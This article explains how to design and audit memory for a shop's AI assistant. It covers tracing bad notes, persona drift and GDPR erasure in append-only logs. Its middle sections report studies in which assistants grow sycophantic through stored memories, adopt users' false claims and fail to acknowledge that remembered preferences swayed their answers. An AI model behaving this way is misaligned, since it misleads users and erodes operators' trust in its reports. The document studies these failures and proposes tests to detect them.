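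### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

If rewriting lets errors persist, a designer can keep the raw records and stop storing the lessons a model draws from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Memory, Worse Agents* with three open models on household chores in a text-based world, shopping on a simulated website, and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on new tasks.

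In the Anti-Persistence design, the memory stores what the agent did and whether it succeeded. Before a new task, the software retrieves up to five similar records, plus one success for contrast when it is studying failures. It can show them to the agent unchanged, or have a model turn them into a set of useful actions, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and deletes the resulting guidance after the task.

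Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, this design succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks. Agents that directly reused stored records succeeded on 53.5%, agents with stored rules on 49.0%, and agents with both on 49.3%. Although the design writes fresh guidance, it needed about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored records and 10.2 for stored rules, partly because some tasks took fewer steps.

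Part of the gain may come from how the software chooses among the four options. A more direct comparison used the same kind of guidance and varied whether the software kept it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
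| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings, though the benefit varied widely. Having a stronger model vet each rule before storing it helped an agent that relied only on rules, raising its success rate on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to the Anti-Persistence agent lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

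Discarding rules also means giving up good ones. On 30 tasks with simulated apps, correct rules raised an agent's success rate from 23% to 40%, while incorrect rules lowered it to 20%. If people have checked a rule and it rarely changes, like the return period, storing it is better than working it out again from old cases.

Errors can also return through the records. If temporary guidance causes a mistake, the task's record contains it, and a model may later draw the same bad lesson from that record. In these benchmarks, each record at least shows whether the attempt succeeded. The shop's notes don't include this, so a model reading them may mistake wrongly accepting a pair of boots for good service.

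### A routine for the shop

As the first step in the routine, the shop should store each transcript with its case note and link the note to the messages it came from. Without the transcript, nobody can rewrite a bad note correctly or find a detail that the note left out. Like the audit log, the transcripts should be inaccessible to the assistant.

The next step is to have the assistant work out guidance anew each time, wherever a mistake would do little harm. The shop can store "Coat, 50 days old: return accepted" as a record of one case, but shouldn't let software turn it into "We accept returns after 50 days." When a similar question comes up, the assistant can read the official policy and a few past cases, and any lesson it draws should be deleted when the chat ends. If a lesson seems worth keeping, an employee can add it to the policies.

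Employees should correct the notes on each new subject early. An employee who has time to check 50 notes a day should probably check the first five on each of ten new subjects rather than 50 at random. Employees should also treat an old subject as new when its rules change. If the shop cuts its return period to 14 days, for example, it should withdraw the notes that reflect the old period, because otherwise the assistant would read a single new entry alongside all the outdated ones.

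### Removing what a bad entry led to

Deleting Monday's note about the coat leaves the other four in place. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a rule doesn't change the records of tasks the agent performed under it, or the rules that a model later drew from those records. The shop also has to remove the entries that came from the bad one. Software can find them if it recorded which entries were in the context when the assistant replied and which conversations each note came from. The audit log described earlier already contains both.

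1. Stop retrieving the bad entry.
2. Find every conversation in which it was in the context, and every note that came from those conversations.
3. Repeat the search for each of those notes, until no new ones turn up.
4. Stop retrieving all of them while the shop decides which to keep.
5. For each suspect note, have a model make the decision again from the customer's original request and the current policies, with the suspect notes left out. Restore the note if the decision is the same.

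The last step is necessary because the search also finds many notes that the error didn't affect. Suppose Monday's note appeared in 20 chats before anyone noticed, each chat produced one note, and each of those 20 notes appeared in five further chats. The search would then find up to 120 descendants. Many would concern customers who returned something after two weeks, and the assistant would have accepted those returns anyway. In most of the six settings that Wang and colleagues examined, rules with at least one suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. That could partly be because some tasks are harder than others.

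Links between notes and transcripts aren't enough to trace everything that came from the error. The note about the boots cites only Tuesday's chat, which doesn't mention the coat. Only the record of what the assistant had retrieved shows the connection. Some descendants have no link at all, such as an exception that a manager added after reading the five notes, so someone has to search the policies for the claim itself. The shop also needs a list of refunds it has already paid because of the error.

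Automatically deleting entries that seem unhelpful can reduce the work, but only with a reliable judge. Xiong and colleagues deleted stored cases that had repeatedly led to poor results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results by the known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

### Counting origins instead of entries

The shop should also watch for claims that keep gaining entries without gaining new origins. Five notes about accepting late returns count as only one piece of evidence if they all go back to Monday's mistake. An origin is something outside the assistant, such as a policy document, an employee's decision, or a customer's statement about something the assistant hadn't already brought up. A customer who says she has 60 days because the assistant told her so is not a second origin. Every night, software can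 count each claim's entries and origins, using the same links it uses to find descendants, and send an employee any claim whose entries have doubled with no new origins.

The search can also use these counts by returning at most one entry per origin. The five notes would then take up one place in the results, leaving room for the official rule. Returning one entry per claim would instead give a lone error the same weight as a well-supported fact. Chen and colleagues tested something close to one entry per claim with two models, in memory stores where 10% of the entries were false at the start. The stores ended up mostly false in 90% of runs, compared with 3% for ordinary ranked search, although unrelated entries filled the leftover places and may have contributed. With one entry per origin, the assistant still gets one mistaken case that contradicts the official rule, so the shop has to specify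 in advance that the rule takes precedence.

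## Checking for persona drift and growing agreement with the user

Even an accurate memory can change how an assistant behaves. Suppose that after one relaxed chat, the shop's summarizer writes "The assistant jokes with this customer and is flexible about deadlines." In the next session, the assistant may take this as a description of how it should behave.

### Three changes and how they appear in a log

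Persona drift is a gradual change in an assistant's tone, stated views or conduct away from its intended character. Stored summaries can carry changes in the assistant's tone, self-description, stated beliefs and readiness to agree with the user.

Changes in tone and self-description are the easiest to find. A reviewer can search the notes for entries about the assistant and compare replies from different months, looking for jokes, endearments or remarks such as "I've always been on your side." A change the customer asked for, such as shorter answers, isn't drift.

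To find changes in stated beliefs, the reviewer looks for questions that the assistant answered differently across sessions even though the policies stayed the same. The reviewer then checks the log of retrieved entries to see which notes were in the context each time.

Sycophancy is a readiness to agree at the expense of accuracy. It is harder to spot because agreeing is correct when the customer is right. The reviewer has to find cases in which the customer was wrong and count how often the assistant corrected her, and how often it gave up a right answer when she objected without new evidence.

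An assistant's replies may not show that remembered preferences influenced them. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave eight models invented user preferences that contradicted the correct answers to financial questions. The test only simulated memory, by putting the preferences in the prompt or having a tool return them. In the tool version of one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 54%, and the model didn't acknowledge the preferences' influence in any of its wrong answers.

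Changes of all three kinds can reinforce themselves. A summary describes how the assistant behaved on Monday. On Thursday the assistant reads this as how it behaves, acts accordingly, and gives the summarizer a second example. As a toy model, suppose the assistant would bend a rule in 5% of chats without any notes, and the notes add $c$ times last month's rate $s_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.05 + c\,s_t$$

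The rate starts at 5% and settles at 10% if $c$ is 0.5, but climbs toward 50% if $c$ is 0.9. If the summaries also overstate the behavior by a fifth, $c$ goes from 0.9 to 1.08, and the rate rises until the assistant bends the rule in every chat. The numbers are invented, but they show why small exaggerations matter when the assistant already follows its notes closely. Checking entries one at a time may not help, since Lin and colleagues warn that many slightly biased memories can change an agent's behavior long before a filter would flag any one of them.

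### When an agent saves a user's claim

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a claim made in one chat affects answers in another. They ran the 1,600 tasks in their benchmark, PASB, with sixteen models in two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. In each task, the user made a claim during a five-turn chat. The software then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session. Only notes that the agent had chosen to write could carry the claim into the new session.

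In one task, the user insisted that people should never discard belongings and should catalog everything under a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. In a new session, the user didn't mention the method when asking for a decluttering guide for clients, but the agent still told the clients to catalog every item.

A separate model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it beyond its original scope. Averaged over these four measures, the failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents decided what to save, so part of the gap could come from some claims being more persuasive or some models more agreeable. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when comparing runs with the same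 model and agent.

Newer models failed less often, but saving a claim still made failure much more likely. In four model families, the latest generation failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. Their predecessors failed in 75.9% and 47.3%, respectively.

The notes also made claims sound more certain. In 38.8% of runs, the stored version gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a background fact. In 25.0%, it no longer showed that the claim came from the user. These figures are rough, because the two rates evidently aren't measured the same way as the rate of saved claims. For one model in Hermes-Agent, the researchers reported overstated notes in 34.1% of runs but saved claims in only 22.8%.

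Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the failure rate when the later questions stayed on the same subject.

| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User tells the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent is told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

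Editing the note worked better than retracting the claim in conversation, even though about three quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes afterwards. A strong instruction not to save the claim, given before the agent could store it, reduced failures to about the level of runs that had saved nothing.

### Memory products and user profiles

In *Recalling Too Well*, a second team at Writer (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. A simulated user defended a misconception in a short chat, the memory system extracted entries from the chat, and a model then answered a related question. The team counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

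On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases when it read the original chat and in 40.2% when it read Mem0's entries. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% with the chat to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the three memory systems.

The researchers mainly blame extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had criticized it. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. Retracting a claim therefore seems to help a good deal if the user does it before the software writes the entry. It helped little in PASB, where the agent had already had a chance to save the claim.

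Zep, one of the tested vendors, objects in its reply, *Sycophancy is a design choice*, that the test prompt told models to answer "solely" from the memories, so they were partly following instructions. Bensal and colleagues' own comparison only partly supports this. With the memory prompt, the rate on moral questions was 31.2% for extracted memories and 21.4% for the original chat. With a minimal prompt, it was 27.7% and 12.6%. The memory prompt raised both rates, but even without it, the rate for extracted memories was more than twice the rate for the original chat.

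In *PersistBench* (2026), which also tests stored memories, most models failed nearly every sycophancy test, and switching the memories off reduced failures substantially.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared stored profiles with long conversations, using two weeks of real chats from 38 students. They asked models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault, and measured the share of replies that didn't suggest that person was at fault. With a short memory profile of the student, this share rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. With the full conversations, it rose by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude.

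The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain much of the difference. The pattern also didn't hold for every model. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable after reading long conversations unrelated to the user.

### Long conversations and measurements inside the model

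Other experiments show how much a model's stated views can change within one context, though they didn't test stored memory. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4's answers on political issues changed in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts, with nobody trying to persuade it.

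The researchers also gave models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. Stated beliefs and choices didn't always change together. When GPT-5 researched political topics itself, its stated positions changed in only 1.7% of cases, but its choices changed in 9.9%. Testing only a model's stated opinions can therefore miss changes in its behavior.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can measure drift more directly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the average activations of three open models as they answered normally and as they played 275 other characters. Subtracting the average for the characters from the average for normal answers gives a direction, $v$. If $h$ is the average activation during a reply, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how close the model is to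 its usual character.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their default assistant persona when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How close a model was to that persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on how close it had been before. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether drift carries over between sessions, but an ordinary request in a new session would probably bring the model back, unless its memory kept reintroducing the character it had drifted into.

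Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a similar measurement for single traits, including sycophancy, in two small open models. The measurement can detect a trait becoming active before the model starts its reply. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait differently when they play different characters, so the measurement may become less reliable when a model drifts. A team that uses a model through an API usually can't see the activations this measurement requires, so it has to test the model's answers instead.

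### The three-store test

An update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows why the shop needs a specific test for sycophancy. The update had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI mainly blamed a combination of training changes. It said user memory had made the effects worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

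The shop can check its own memory store by asking the assistant the same questions with three versions of it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) makes a related comparison between using a memory system, no memory and the full conversation.

1. Write 200 questions for each of four measures: tone, stated positions, false claims by a customer, and true claims by a customer. The true claims are there to catch an assistant that avoids sycophancy by contradicting everyone. Some questions about positions should require the assistant to choose an action.
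2. Prepare an empty store, a copy of the current store, and a copy without any entries that describe the assistant. Put neutral text of the same length in place of the removed entries, so that other notes don't take their places in the search results.
3. Ask each question in a fresh session with each store, using the same model, system prompt and search settings. Discard anything the sessions write.
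4. Have a judge who doesn't know which store was used score the answers. The judge should also note whether the assistant acknowledged any conflict between a stored preference and the evidence, a measure that Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) recommends.
5. Repeat the test every month with the same questions and the same sample of customers.

The results might look like this. All the figures are illustrative.

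| Measure | Month | Empty store | Current store | Self-descriptions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone outside the shop's guidelines | January | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| | June | 4% | 22% | 7% |
| Position differs from the approved one | January | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| | June | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| Agrees with a false claim | January | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| | June | 16% | 34% | 28% |
| Rejects a true claim | January | 5% | 4% | 4% |
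| | June | 5% | 4% | 4% |

In June, tone problems were 18 percentage points more common with the current store than with an empty one. Removing the self-descriptions eliminated 15 of those points but had almost no effect on stated positions, so the shop should look for the cause of the change in positions among other entries, such as customers' claims.

The rise in agreement with false claims has at least two causes. Agreement rose by 6 points even with the empty store, which suggests a change in the model or its instructions. The gap between the empty and current stores also grew, from 4 points to 18, and that increase comes from memory. Agreement fell from 34% to 28% when the shop removed the self-descriptions, but this could be chance, because with 200 questions the standard error of such a difference is up to about 5 points. The shop should ask more questions before acting on this result.

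If the current store does worse than the empty one, the shop should also try a store filled with unrelated text of the same length. Jain and colleagues found that some models become more agreeable just because the context is longer.

### Weighing the remedies

The evidence is strongest for storing what users say as attributed claims. A customer's belief about the return period could become an entry like this:

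```yaml
claim: customers have 60 days to return a coat
said_by: customer
date: 2026-05-04
status: disputed     # the policy allows 30 days
```

The `status` field matters as much as the speaker's name. When Bensal and colleagues made Mem0 include the assistant's side of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the entries with prose summaries of both sides reduced it to 12.8%. Both methods slightly improved factual recall. A warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5% and slightly reduced recall.

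This complicates the earlier advice to create entries only from the customer's messages. Leaving out the assistant's messages keeps its mistakes out of memory, but also its corrections. A status field can preserve the disagreement without quoting the assistant, and the summarizer can check disputed claims against the official policy. Bensal and colleagues used a cruder method that included the assistant's messages but labelled them as the user's, so the memory often recorded the misconception and its correction as one person's conflicting views.

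Banning entries about the assistant itself is easy and loses little information, because the shop can store "The customer asked for short answers" instead of "The assistant gives this customer short answers." The argument for this rule relies mainly on the feedback mechanism, because PASB and *Recalling Too Well* tested users' claims, not descriptions of the assistant. A filter will miss indirect descriptions, such as "The customer enjoys our running joke about deadlines." The three-store test can show whether the rule is worth enforcing strictly in a particular system.

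The shop can also load a fixed description of the assistant's character from read-only memory at the start of every session. This gives the assistant a consistent starting point and reviewers a standard for judging its tone. It is less clear how well this prevents drift. Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt in the conversations where they drifted, so their results don't show whether a written description would have prevented it. They found that keeping activations within the normal range reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, but the shop can't control activations through an API.

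As with the read-only refund policies, the model may still follow a note that contradicts the fixed description, such as the one about being flexible with deadlines. The shop should also remove the note, and keep customers' requests about tone in a separate field that can't override the refund rules.

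## Erasing and correcting personal data in a record that is never overwritten

When the shop deletes a note from its assistant's memory, the assistant stops reading it, but the conversation behind the note stays in the transcripts and the audit log. Suppose the customer with the coat explained on Monday that she was pregnant and the coat no longer fit, and the summarizer wrote "Pregnant, wants to return coat." In June she asks the shop to erase both the conversation and the note. The shop can't do this in a log that never loses an entry, but if it can remove entries unnoticed, the log will be poor evidence in a dispute.

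### What the customer can ask for

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes the transcript, the note and usually the customer number. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose an organization uses it for, and up to date where necessary. It also limits storage, so an organization may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions such as research and public archives.
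- Article 12 gives the organization one month to respond to a request. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person within the first.
- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement.
- Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased without undue delay if one of several grounds applies.

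The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists grounds for erasure, which include that the organization no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the data was used unlawfully. Article 17 lets an organization keep data it needs for a legal claim or to comply with EU or national law, and has further exceptions for free expression, public health and research.

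The shop will therefore often have to erase part of a record. It may need the amount and date of the refund for its accounts, and it may keep the relevant part of the chat while she disputes the refund. Neither reason is likely to justify keeping the note about her pregnancy.

### Why a correction doesn't erase anything

In an append-only log, the shop can correct a mistake only by adding an entry. If the summarizer wrote that the customer asked for two refunds when she asked for only one, the shop can append a correction that refers to the original note. This may satisfy Article 16, depending on what the shop uses the record for. The shop can keep both entries in the audit log, because the original is an accurate record of what the summarizer wrote. But it should replace the note in the assistant's memory, where it is a false statement about the customer and a search might return it without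 the correction.

Erasure differs from correction because the customer wants the information gone even though it is true. An appended entry such as "Disregard the note about her pregnancy" would repeat what she asked the shop to erase.

### Guidance written for blockchains

The closest official guidance on append-only records is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. A blockchain is a hash-chained log. Many parties typically hold copies of it, so they must all cooperate to delete an entry. Parts of the guidelines exclude a chain that one organization runs for itself, as the shop's log would be. But the EDPB expects such organizations to assess whether they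 need a chain, and suggests that the protective measures in the guidelines could be useful to them too.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) called it a misinterpretation to argue, as some commenters on the draft had, that a blockchain's immutability takes precedence over the GDPR. It also warns that the operator may have to delete the whole chain if the designers did not provide for deletion.

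The EDPB considers encrypted data to be personal data. Destroying the key makes the data unintelligible only if nobody has copied the key, and only until someone breaks the encryption. If an organization keeps a chain forever, even the best current encryption will eventually be out of date.

Hashes of personal data also count as personal data. There are only 36,525 possible birth dates in a century, so a computer that tries a million hashes a second can find the date behind a plain hash in about 0.04 seconds at most. The EDPB therefore recommends adding a long random number (a salt) or a secret key before hashing. Once the operator destroys the original text and the salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the person.

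The guidelines aren't entirely consistent about hashes. The EDPB lists a keyed hash among the better options when an organization has to put personal data on a chain, but later advises against recording personal data there in plain, encrypted or hashed form, because erasure requests are so hard to grant. The cautious reading is that a salted hash is acceptable only if the operator can reliably destroy everything that connects it to a person. If the operator doesn't need proof of integrity as strong as a chain provides, the EDPB recommends a different technology.

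At the same meeting, the EDPB announced guidelines on anonymisation and on collecting web data for generative AI, according to PPC Land (2026). The anonymisation guidelines may matter to the shop because the EDPB accepts truly anonymising data as an alternative to deleting it.

### Duties to keep logs

Some laws require organizations to keep records that a customer might want erased. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. An assistant that answers questions about coats probably isn't high-risk, but the same software could be if it were used in hiring.

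Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the companies that provide such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending act, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

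The six-month minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR lets an organization refuse erasure when EU law requires it to keep the data. The two laws together don't settle every case, but a designer can avoid much of the conflict. The events recorded under Article 12 are meant to help people identify risks and monitor the system, and a log can often do this without a customer's exact words. The log may only need to record that the assistant retrieved entry 212 and recommended rejection, while the text of entry 212 is stored elsewhere.

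Courts can also stop a deletion. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. A US order isn't a duty under EU or national law, so a company that received one would have to rely on another exception to the right to erasure, such as the one for legal claims. The shop's software needs a way to suspend deletion for particular chats, since nobody can recover a record once its key is deleted.

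### One request in five places

To erase what the customer said about her pregnancy, the shop has to deal with at least five places.

| Place | What it holds | What the shop does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Her message | Deletes the message and any reply that repeats it | The summarizer reads the chat again before the deletion |
| Summary | "Pregnant, wants to return coat" | Deletes the note and checks later notes based on it | A later note repeats the detail |
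| Search index | The note's words, or numbers that represent its meaning | Removes the entry and rebuilds that part of the index | The index hides the entry but keeps it in the file |
| Backups | Copies of the first three | Destroys the key, or waits for the backups to expire | Someone restores a backup, and the note returns |
| Log hashes | A hash of her message | Destroys the salt | There was no salt, so anyone can test a guess |

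The shop should withdraw the chat from the summarizer before deleting the transcript and the note. If it deletes the note on Monday afternoon but leaves the transcript in that night's batch, the summarizer will write the note again. The shop should also keep a list of the numbers of erased records, with no names or content, so that it can repeat the deletions after restoring a backup.

Ordinary delete commands often leave text on the disk. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in simulated conversations and then deleted the messages containing them. All 35 were still in unused parts of the database file. The search index had only marked its entries as deleted, and after undoing those marks, the researchers could identify 26 of the secrets from the stored numbers. They also found that version 2.2.1 of the memory software Mem0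 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

### Keeping the text outside the log

The most straightforward design keeps personal text in an ordinary database and puts only a salted hash in the log. If $m_i$ is the text of entry $i$ and $r_i$ is its salt, then

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

The software stores $c_i$ in the log and computes the next link from it instead of from the text. When the customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys $m_i$ and $r_i$ but keeps $c_i$, so a checker can still verify every link in the chain. If the software had computed the link from the text, a checker couldn't recompute it after the deletion, and couldn't tell a lawful erasure from tampering.

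A 128-bit salt has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values to try with each guess at the text, so testing likely sentences is hopeless. The details stored with the hash need the same care, because a log entry with the customer's number, the time and the word "maternity" in a file name would reveal a good deal even without her message. The shop can label each chat with a random number and keep the table that connects chats to customers outside the log, where it can delete her row.

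After erasure, the shop can no longer prove what the assistant told her, but she can still prove it to the shop if she kept her transcript with its salt and proof. This is fair to her but puts the shop at a disadvantage in a dispute, which is a practical reason for the exception for legal claims.

### Destroying a key for each person

Deleting text from backups is slow, especially on media that don't allow selective overwriting. The shop can instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies the shop has forgotten about. The keys need separate storage and separate, short-lived backups, because text can still be read from a backup that also contains its key.

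Since the encrypted text remains, the EDPB's warning about aging encryption applies. The shop should therefore delete the live copies as well and rely on destroying the key mainly for backups.

One key per customer works well when a customer wants everything erased. It works less well when she wants the shop to forget one message but remember her shoe size. It also doesn't cover text about her that the software stored under another key. For example, a summarizer that looks for general lessons might write "A pregnant customer was upset about the 30-day rule" in a shared file.

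Ameur and colleagues designed a system called LinEra for text that a model derives from other text. In LinEra, the key to each note depends on the keys to everything the model read when it wrote the note:

$$k_{\text{note}} = \mathrm{HKDF}(k_1 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_m \,\|\, F(S, t))$$

Here $k_1$ to $k_m$ are the keys to the messages and notes in the model's context, $F(S,t)$ is a secret value that belongs to the new note, and HKDF is a standard function for turning secrets into keys. Nobody can compute the note's key without all of these inputs. Destroying the key to Monday's message therefore makes Monday's note unreadable, along with every later note written with Monday's note in context. This works even if the shop doesn't know where the copies are.

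The software can destroy one message's key without storing a separate key for every message. It computes the keys from a master secret at the top of a tree, with one message at the end of each branch. To destroy a message's key, it discards the master secret and keeps only the secrets for the branches that don't lead to that message. In LinEra, this adds at most 32 secrets of 40 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes, per deletion.

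In the largest test, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote memories from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets. The researchers then deleted the 71 messages that held the secrets and assumed that an attacker had every file and all the remaining keys.

| Method | Secrets the attacker recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each message and note | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra | 0 of 71 |

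Separate keys helped little because the model had already copied most of the secrets into its notes, which had their own keys. The researchers didn't test using one key per person, which would have covered those notes if the software had stored them all under that person's key. The model was small by 2026 standards, but the smallest model they tested copied secrets into its notes less often than it did, so a stronger model won't necessarily leak less.

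### What thorough erasure costs

LinEra also erases notes unrelated to the deleted message, because it can't identify which parts of the context influenced the model. If a note depends on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the note has about a $(1-p)^f$ chance of surviving. When $p$ is 1%, a note based on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 messages has about a 16% chance.

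Lin and colleagues found that deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the model's notes when it summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. In the first case, the score for answers based on the remaining notes fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, and rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages brought it back to 27.9. With four-message notes, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

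Ameur and colleagues also tried a less drastic version, which linked each note only to the three most similar items in the context. This kept more notes, but in the test with whole-session summaries, the subjects of 13 of the 71 secrets were still readable in surviving notes.

These results suggest that the shop should run the summarizer on one customer at a time. If it reads 500 customers' chats in a single prompt, one erasure request makes every note from that night unreadable. This conflicts with the earlier advice to group chats by type, such as refunds and deliveries, which helped models write more useful notes. A reasonable compromise is to write personal notes separately for each customer, and to remove names and other personal details from any text the summarizer uses to find general patterns.

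### Redaction and deletion in current products

Redaction removes a record's content but keeps evidence that the record existed. In Managed Agents, a developer can redact an old version of a memory entry. According to Anthropic, this empties the text, the file path, the size and the content hash. The version still shows who made the change and when. Removing the hash is sensible because Anthropic computes it from the text alone, so anyone with access to it could use it to confirm a guess at the deleted text.

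Developers can't redact the current version of an entry, so they first have to delete the entry or write a new version, and then redact each old version that contains the detail. Deleting an entry leaves its earlier versions available, and some may remain after 30 days because Anthropic keeps the most recent versions whatever their age. The record of a deletion has no text or hash, but it apparently keeps the file path. If the entry was named after the customer, her name would stay in the history until a developer redacted that record too.

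A redaction also doesn't erase copies of the note elsewhere. The session's event stream may contain the note because the agent read it during the session. If the shop ran a dream, the old store and the new one can both contain the note, each with its own history. If the shop exported versions to its own log, it has to erase the detail there itself. If it copied Anthropic's content hash into that log, it would have a permanent unsalted hash of her personal data, so it should compute its own salted hash instead.

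ChatGPT users have to do some of this tracking themselves. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the information from past chats. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete both the memory and the original chat, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete it. If users turn memory off and later turn it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats they kept.

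OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user turns off the setting that draws on past chats, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. If the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models. Deleting stored text doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it in training.

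### Checking that the information is gone

Verified forgetting requires that probes reveal deleted content with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The shop has to test this, because a confirmation that the software deleted a record doesn't show that the information is gone. The main test should use an invented customer, because testing with a real customer's secret would require the shop to keep a copy to compare the answers with. The shop can have the invented customer mention a five-digit locker code, wait until the summarizer has written notes about it, and then send an erasure request through the normal process.

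Lin and colleagues describe several 2026 benchmarks that suggest what to check after a deletion. *MemCut* distinguishes what ordinary search returns from what a model can recover by reading the surviving records directly. An assistant could pass the search test because its search ranks a leftover note too low to appear. *AfterDeleteBench* checks whether an agent can reconstruct deleted content, write it back into memory, or recall it in a later session. *Bemula* also checks whether the system kept the memories nobody asked it to delete, so a system can't do well by erasing everything.

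The shop's test could have these steps:

1. Before the deletion, ask the assistant for the code to confirm that it can find it.
2. After the deletion, ask again in different ways, search the index directly, and look for the code in the database files.
3. Give the surviving notes to another model and ask it to work out the code.
4. Repeat the test after the next nightly summary and after restoring a backup.
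5. Check that the assistant still remembers the invented customer's other details.

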